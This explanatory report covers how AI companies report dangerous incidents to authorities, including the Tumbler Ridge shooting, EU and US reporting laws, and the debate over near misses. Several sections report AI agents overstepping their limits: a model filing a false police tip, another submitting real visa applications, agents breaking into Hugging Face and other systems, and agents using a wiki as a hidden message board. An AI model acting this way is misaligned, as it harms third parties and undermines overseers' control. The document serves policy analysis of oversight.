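# Incident reporting between AI companies and public authorities

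## What a reporting channel is and how one can fail

Incident reporting is how companies that build or run AI systems tell police, regulators and emergency bodies about dangerous events. For example, a user may seem to be planning violence, an intruder may gain access to a company's models, or an AI model may break into someone's computers without being instructed to. The companies often learn of these events first because the conversations and activity logs are on their own servers. Since 2025, California and New York have joined the European Union in requiring some reports, but companies still largely decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a particular user.

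In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided against it and closed the account. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, first at home and then at a nearby school. According to AP (2026), OpenAI went to the police only when it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had seen no credible or imminent planning. The police had a record of the shooter from earlier contacts over mental health, but they heard from OpenAI only after the attack. As a result, nobody had both the conversations and the police history during the eight months before the killings. It is impossible to know whether officers with both would have prevented them. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI for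 failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

### The stages of a channel

A reporting channel is the route from a company noticing an event to an authority acting on it and replying to the company. It has eight stages: detection, internal review, the decision to report, the choice of recipient, transmission, triage, action and feedback. A failure at any stage can stop the information from getting through.

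Companies detect most trouble automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that screen what users type and what the model produces, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic searches of stored logs. These layers still miss things. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure suggests how much a company would miss if it relied on monitors alone, but it doesn't estimate how many dangerous users go unseen, because the incidents were faults in running services rather than crimes. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it discovered a second account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge shooter only once the shooter's name was public, according to a letter to the Canadian government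 from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy.

At the next stage, internal review, OpenAI's reviewers concluded that the first account broke the company's rules but did not warrant a referral, meaning a report about a particular user that a company sends to the police on its own initiative. The channel therefore failed at the decision to report, after detection had worked. OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria.

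A company that decides to report must still choose a recipient and get the message to someone who will read it. At the request of Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with the country's police, which suggests it had no established way to reach them before.

Authorities that receive incident reports triage them, which means sorting them by urgency and credibility. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders and claimed to recall someone near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip was false, and it went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator, according to *Anthropic AI model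 made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026). This was the right result, but perhaps by luck, as officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. A real witness who wrote something equally vague might have had their tip sent there too.

Action depends on the recipient's powers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing regulators may not need new AI-specific powers to address the risks that reports reveal, and that a review of their current powers would show any gaps. Feedback means that the authority tells the company what became of its report. Without it, the company cannot tell whether it is reporting too much or too little.

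### Three kinds of event

Who should receive a report depends on what happened. Misuse is a person's harmful use of an AI system. If the harm is violence, the report should go to the police, who need a name, a place and the user's words.

When an AI company is attacked, it is the victim, and a computer-security agency needs the technical traces of the intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* includes an example from inside the supply chain. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They did not take model weights, the files that make up a model, or reach customer data.

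A control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator. An agent is a model equipped to act, for instance by running commands or filling in forms. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system is the target. If an outsider hijacks an agent by planting text for it to read, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, which puts the event closer to an attack. They also define a near miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

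Control incidents can occur without hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model assigned to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

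Such an event may need to be reported to several recipients at once. The affected organisation may not know that anything happened, and the government may want to know what the model did and which safeguard failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that the company briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency concerned. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House then told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the White House's new task force put an official in charge of designing a reporting process some days later, so developers initially had no settled place at the federal level to send their reports.

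### Where the time goes

Delay builds up between the event and its detection, between detection and the report, and between the report and the authority's action. In the Philadelphia case, Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police heard on 7 October, so detection took 72 days and reporting took nine. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but almost nine tenths of that time had passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of the tip. The dates in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) imply that the police, once told, needed at most three days to find the submission in the website's records and confirm that nobody had forwarded it.

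A legal deadline for reporting an incident usually runs from when the company learns of it, so it doesn't limit how long detection takes. Sidhu and colleagues summarise California's main limit as 15 days. That law doesn't cover a false tip that hurt nobody, but if a 15-day limit had applied, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, and the police would still have learned of the tip 81 days after it arrived.

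Detection was slow in other cases too. The contractors' route into Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks until an outsider alerted the company, which then contained it within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test in January 2026, and that Anthropic did not find out until August.

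In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had detected the account by June 2025 but did not report it until eight months later. A deadline alone would not have shortened this delay, because the company had already judged that there was nothing to report.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The company can get that judgement wrong by missing a real case or by raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the company reports. Precision is the share of its reports that concern a real case. Suppose a company examines 10,000 events, of which 100 are real dangers and 9,900 are harmless. The table compares a strict reporting threshold with a loose one, using invented numbers.

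| Threshold | Real cases reported | Real cases missed | False alarms | All reports | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% |
| Loose | 90 | 10 | 810 | 900 | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |

Loosening the threshold lets the company catch 30 more real cases but also sends 720 more false alarms, or 24 for each extra case. This happens because dangerous and harmless events look alike. For example, a crime novelist and a would-be killer may type some of the same sentences. The clearest cases already pass the strict threshold, so a looser one mostly adds ambiguous events, far more of which are harmless than dangerous. Better evidence can raise both precision and the share of real cases caught, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. This is one reason to bring in subject experts, as OpenAI did when it asked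 mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases. Where real cases are far rarer than one in a hundred, as they are among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, precision can fall sharply even with a very accurate detector.

The recipient of the reports sees every false alarm, but a missed case stays hidden until harm occurs or somebody looks again. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, found three break-ins by its models but missed one from January because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found the three known incidents, the January one, and no others as severe. The original search therefore had a sensitivity of at most 75%, since there may be cases that neither search found. The wider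 scan's first pass had very low precision, with four incidents among 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic could tolerate this because Claude did the second review, but a police unit could not.

### Three tests of a channel

A channel has to be timely, trusted by both sides, and usable even as the volume of reports grows. It is timely if the three intervals add up to less than the time in which somebody could still prevent or limit the harm. A report can meet the legal deadline and fail this test, as the Philadelphia dates suggest.

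Companies and officials need to trust each other for a reporting channel to work. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that fears legal action therefore has a reason to write less. Officials need to believe that what they are told is complete. After Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked the company for its logs and for the number of times in the past year that an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic replied within the month, but Casar wrote back that the answer was "insufficient" and that the company had not released the logs.

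The number of reports matters because the recipient's staff does not grow with it. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that a police unit can investigate 150 reports. Its officers reach all 60 real cases under the strict threshold. The loose threshold gives them 900 reports containing 90 real cases, and if they can't tell which to open first, they can expect to reach about 15 of those cases. Loosening the threshold therefore makes the channel as a whole less sensitive, even though the company reports more real cases. Good triage can recover some of the loss, but only if the reports contain enough detail to sort them by.

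### Public incident databases

Public incident databases work quite differently from a reporting channel. One of the largest is the AI Incident Database, whose editors gather published accounts, mainly news stories, of harm or near harm involving AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Its founders modelled it on aviation's shared accident records, but aviation has investigators who establish what went wrong, and press reports seldom contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The editors have tried to make up for this by recording public responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found such responses for only 5.8% of new incidents.

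The databases reveal events that a company's own monitors miss or that a company would rather not mention, and researchers can study them for patterns. But the entries come too late for anyone who needs to intervene. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry with the letter from OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge that O'Leary wrote after the deaths. A confidential report can reach a body with the power to act while it can still intervene, and it can include information that no company should publish, such as a user's name or an unrepaired flaw. Anthropic's October 2026 account of its models' behaviour on real websites left out the names of most of the organisations involved and much of the detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic had notified the government agencies among them directly.

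## Which frontier-AI events must be reported, and to whom

When a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, learns that one of its agents broke into another firm's servers, it has to work out which governments it must tell, and how soon. The answer depends partly on where the company does business and which model it was running, but mostly on what damage the agent did. The European Union and California already have reporting laws for such companies, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

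| Rule | What the company must report | Recipient | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed by name | As above | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Since August 2025 |
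| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable emergency authority if life is in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Since January 2026 |
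| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | State authorities | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| US federal law | No general duty | None settled | None settled | Reporting process in preparation |

None of these rules makes a company report a user who seems to be planning violence but has not yet hurt anyone.

### The European Union

The AI Act places its main duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55 they must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four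 kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't set deadlines in days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 does. Companies can sign the Code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory commits to sending an initial report within a fixed time of becoming aware of its model's involvement in an incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company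 then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

A company has longer to report a death than an intrusion, probably because an intrusion or a power failure can spread while the company is still writing its report, so the authorities can do more with early notice.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duty also applies to companies that have not signed. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI signed in 2025 and that the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

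Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days, or ten if somebody died, or two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or broke the law on a wide scale. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If a frontier developer's model runs inside another company's hiring software, that other company is usually the provider and would normally make the report.

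### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
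- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Only the deception trigger can therefore cover a warning sign before anyone is harmed, and to apply it the developer must judge what the model's behaviour implies about a disaster that has not happened.

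Under the law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report contains the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later if it learns more, so it has little reason to wait until its investigation is finished.

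If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority appropriate to the event, such as the police. This rule covers only critical safety incidents, although *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes it as covering any accident that poses such a risk. If a model gave one person dangerous instructions, for example, that might put a life at risk without meeting any of the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

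Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that both developers and members of the public can report incidents through the state's online portal. An outside researcher or the victim of a break-in can therefore report an incident that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

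The duty to report applies to frontier developers of any size. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover what might go wrong, so a developer could send one without mentioning an event that had already occurred. Only these larger developers can be fined for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is 300 times as high.

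New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta. New York's reports will go to an office within its Department of Financial Services. A company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline, since it gains little by waiting until the fifteenth day to tell California. The shorter deadline doesn't affect events outside the definition, and Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

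### The federal government

No federal law requires all AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes more general laws that may apply. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products. These laws protect investors, customers and people whose data is exposed, so a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone if there was no data breach and no effect on its business.

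Some of these gaps may narrow. According to Hoefer's article, Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public, after which the four-day rule would apply to it. A federal rule on reporting cyber-incidents in critical infrastructure was still waiting for White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Merken and Scarcella mention a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

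The White House has so far relied on pressure. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day work period. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

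At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which mentions no threshold, form or deadline. Reuters also says that members discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026), a post on a software company's website, describes a 12-month limit on regulatory liability for AI companies that report. A compliance officer should not rely on that limit without confirmation from a regulator, since Reuters mentions such protection only for infrastructure operators.

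The most detailed federal text is the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, whose definitions of a control incident and a near miss appear in the previous section. The last three of its ten practices concern reporting and advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) notes that all ten are voluntary. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says the guidance is meant especially for models that a company has not yet released or is running with reduced safeguards. It therefore gives developers advice on events that the state laws tend to leave out.

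The federal guidance defines a control incident far more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. The definition requires no injury or damage, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical equipment. The NSA's press release defines control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that worked from the press release might not count a case in which an agent disabled its own monitoring and did nothing further, although the guidance would cover it. The agencies also tell companies to set their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and classify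 the same event differently.

Voluntary federal standards could still become binding through California law. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. If Michael's process produces a suitable document, a company could end up reporting to the federal government instead of separately to California.

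### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published an account and let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate. The event is a good test of the rules because many people would assume a company had to report it.

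California apparently did not require a report of the break-in, which officials said fell below the state's mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). The policy brief, from an AI governance research institute, cites the local news site Mission Local. Most of the state's definition clearly does not fit the break-in. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion.

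The deception trigger is harder to rule out. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so OpenAI might struggle to argue that it had designed the test to make agents deceive their developer. But the trigger also requires that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anybody. Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, careful lawyers could disagree about how much that raised the risk, and the company makes the first judgement.

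OpenAI notified the AI Office in Europe. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to, because they read the term "serious incident" in two ways.

The narrow reading treats the four harms in Article 3 as a complete list. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover the break-in, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. On this view, lawmakers could have included cyberattacks but did not, and a company facing large fines should be able to rely on the words of the law.

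Under the broad reading, a serious cyberattack by a model is a serious incident. The Code of Practice supports this reading because it sets a separate five-day deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach" and includes cyberattacks in that category. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A cyberattack could also arguably fall under one of the four harms. Intruders who reach personal data, for instance, may cause a breach of data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. Damage to computer systems might count as harm to property if it were serious enough. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

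It is also not entirely clear whether the Act covers events in testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. But one of its recitals refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, though recitals create no duties of their own. If an unreleased model broke into a third party's servers during a test, the company might argue that the exclusion applies. The Commission could answer that the test stopped being purely internal when it reached those servers.

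On the text of the Act alone, the narrow reading seems stronger, because a break-in is not one of the listed harms and the Commission cannot add to a statute by issuing guidelines. But a company that signed the Code relies on it to show that it complies with the Act, and the Code sets a deadline for this kind of event, so it is safer for the company to report within five days. The AI Office has since judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This suggests that the Commission considers the break-in within its remit, but it does not settle the legal question, because the Commission can also demand information about events that nobody had to report.

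### Events that companies did not report

Companies have not reported every known case to the AI Office. In September 2026, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws.

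Euractiv's headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but its article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no serious incident under either reading. If the researchers are right, the agents tried to do something dangerous, and whether that was reportable depends on whether they succeeded and what followed. OpenAI has the logs that could settle the matter. When a company decides an event is below the threshold and sends nothing, the regulator has no file to check that decision against, and in this case outsiders had to raise the question.

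Another case shows how hard it can be to establish what a company has reported. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the wiki and asks why it would do so for an event that caused none of the four harms. Euractiv, which had covered the same remarks by the Commission, reports that OpenAI filed one for Hugging Face but not for the wiki. Euractiv is more likely to be right because it had questioned the Commission directly, while Hennis was commenting on the news for a consultancy's website.

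If so, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the worst of these three cases, but not the other two. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty to report narrowly. That is plausible, but three cases are little evidence, and a company that read the duty broadly might also have reported only the break-in if it believed the RubyGems and wiki activity was harmless.

Companies have also been slow to tell the people affected. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a website for Australian Medicare statistics, but waited a month to tell the government and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A short initial report that the company can amend, like the one California uses, would have suited that situation.

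In another case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public almost two months later, when a newspaper asked. SB 53 requires a model's developer to report incidents, but not a laboratory that tests someone else's model, even though the laboratory may be the first to see what happened. The laboratory could report voluntarily through California's public portal. A developer that never hears from its testers has not discovered the incident, so it has no deadline to meet.

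### Whether to require reports of near misses

The US state laws and, on the narrow reading, the AI Act define reportable incidents mainly by listing harms. The case for this approach is that a company can usually tell whether somebody died or a power grid failed, but may argue for weeks about whether something "could have" gone badly. In *All Governances Papers*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research draws a comparison with a company's own cybersecurity team. If the team's definition of an incident is too complicated, it takes longer to decide whether an event counts, which gives attackers more time to do damage. The team also wastes effort if the definition is too wide and misses attacks if it is too narrow.

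A list of harms also limits the number of reports. The October guidance advises companies to build their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that assumption is right, near misses are routine in testing capable agents. Anthropic's search of its own records, described in the previous section, flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found four break-ins among them. Most of the rest were presumably not near misses either, but if near misses had to be reported, somebody would have to decide which transcripts qualified, and a company that feared a fine would be tempted to report the doubtful ones too.

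Even a harm-based rule leaves some uncertainty about what must be reported. The EU's definition qualifies most of its harms with "serious" or "irreversible", and the disagreement over Hugging Face arose under a list of harms. The harm from a break-in can also take months to appear, for example if someone misuses stolen data. A company that waits to see whether an event was harmful may lose the chance to help others limit the damage.

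GovAI, which makes the main argument on the other side, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its evidence is that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, voluntary disclosures, the companies that agents broke into, and government evaluators, not through mandatory reporting. It also points out that even limited, voluntary investigations of cases such as Hugging Face produced concrete safety lessons that other developers could use.

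How much harm an agent does depends largely on what it reaches. An agent that escapes its test environment and gets into a file-sharing service has defeated the same safeguards as one that gets into a hospital, and an engineer trying to prevent the next escape would want to know about both. A law that counts only deaths and injuries would record only the hospital case. So far, no known case of an agent breaking into other people's systems has clearly met the American definition.

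One can accept much of this argument without requiring companies to report near misses. Under the federal definitions, the Hugging Face break-in was a control incident rather than a near miss, because agents breached the limits on their task and compromised another company's systems. California's law did not cover it because nobody was hurt. Lawmakers could close that gap by adding a trigger for agents that gain unauthorised access to a third party's systems, without requiring companies to report every attempt. This trigger would be nearly as easy to apply as one based on injury. It would have covered Hugging Face, the Australian breach and the companies that Gemini hacked, but would probably have covered RubyGems only if the researchers' account is correct and the agents got in.

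A more ambitious proposal drops harm as the test for what must be reported. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, a set of claims about why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, a single escape would be reportable even if the agent did nothing afterwards.

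The advantage of this approach is that the threshold adjusts to each model, and a developer would not need to report a blocked attempt it had predicted. The weakness is that developers write the claims and could make them vague so that few events would count against them. An agency would need enough expertise to send a vague case back. The cases would also come before deployment but possibly after much of the internal testing, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

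Near misses that stay inside a company are harder to deal with, but companies already have some reason to record them. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but that the Code of Practice requires signatories to consider them when they identify risks, update their report on a model and decide whether to reassess their safety framework. Regulators could ask for a periodic summary drawn from those records. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk show that a state can collect such material without an urgent report for each event. A summary would arrive too late to help in an emergency, but that delay matters less for near misses because the emergency was avoided.

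The case for urgent, individual reports of near misses is weaker at present, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. A regulator could read every report carefully if a large developer had ten serious near misses a year, but with ten thousand it would need a way to rank them, and the federal agencies have yet to settle on severity scores. NIST is still working on related questions. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists among its future tasks sharing incident information and dividing responsibility more clearly between those who develop, deploy and use AI models.

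## When to report a user to the police

The frontier-AI laws leave each company to decide when to tell the police about a user who seems to be planning violence. The decision is hardest when a conversation alarms its reviewers but contains no clear plan. OpenAI faced such a case in June 2025. Its decision has since led to dozens of lawsuits, and a Canadian minister has cited the case in support of a bill now before Parliament.

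### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, the future Tumbler Ridge shooter described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary put it, so the leaders decided not to alert the police and the company only banned the account.

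The local police already knew the teenager, had visited the home several times and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral might have led them to do so again.

On 10 February 2026 the teenager killed two family members, five students and a teacher, and injured about two dozen other people. OpenAI found out only afterwards that the shooter had kept using ChatGPT through a second account despite the ban. Because it had not linked the two accounts, OpenAI had lost track of someone who had worried its own staff. Any company that bans a user without telling anyone risks losing track of them in the same way.

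People disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. In September 2026, thirty people who were at the school during the attack sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their main new allegation, which is that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, but the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team took part or that public relations played any role. His quoted remarks do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral, and the Wall Street Journal's account supports at least the claim that some employees wanted one. The plaintiffs make the rest of the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot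 yet prove directly.

The content of the conversations is also unclear. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT had discussed an attack on a classroom with the shooter and suggested presenting violent requests as fiction. If those exchanges were on the first account, OpenAI's reviewers may have had strong evidence, but if they were on the second, probably nobody at the company read them before the attack.

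Outsiders cannot yet settle the question. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

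### How OpenAI decides now

O'Leary said that OpenAI had been revising its criteria with outside experts for several months before it wrote to the government in late February 2026. The new criteria, which no longer depend on a stated target, means and time, would have led OpenAI to refer the shooter's first account. O'Leary did not mention any review of other accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review would take fairly little work, since staff have already picked out and read those conversations, and it might find other users whom the company would now refer.

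OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure, which has four main steps:

1. **Detection.** Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, and larger models that reason about a conversation.
2. **Review.** A trained employee reads the flagged conversation along with the messages around it and the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
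3. **Investigation.** Staff examine a small share of cases in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. **Referral.** If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The last step, notifying the police, used to sound more optional. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier version of the rule, which OpenAI published amid coverage of violent incidents such as a murder-suicide in Connecticut. That version allowed reviewers to report an imminent threat, whereas OpenAI now says it does notify the police. But the company still judges what counts as imminent, and the new flexibility about targets and timing makes that judgement harder for outsiders to check.

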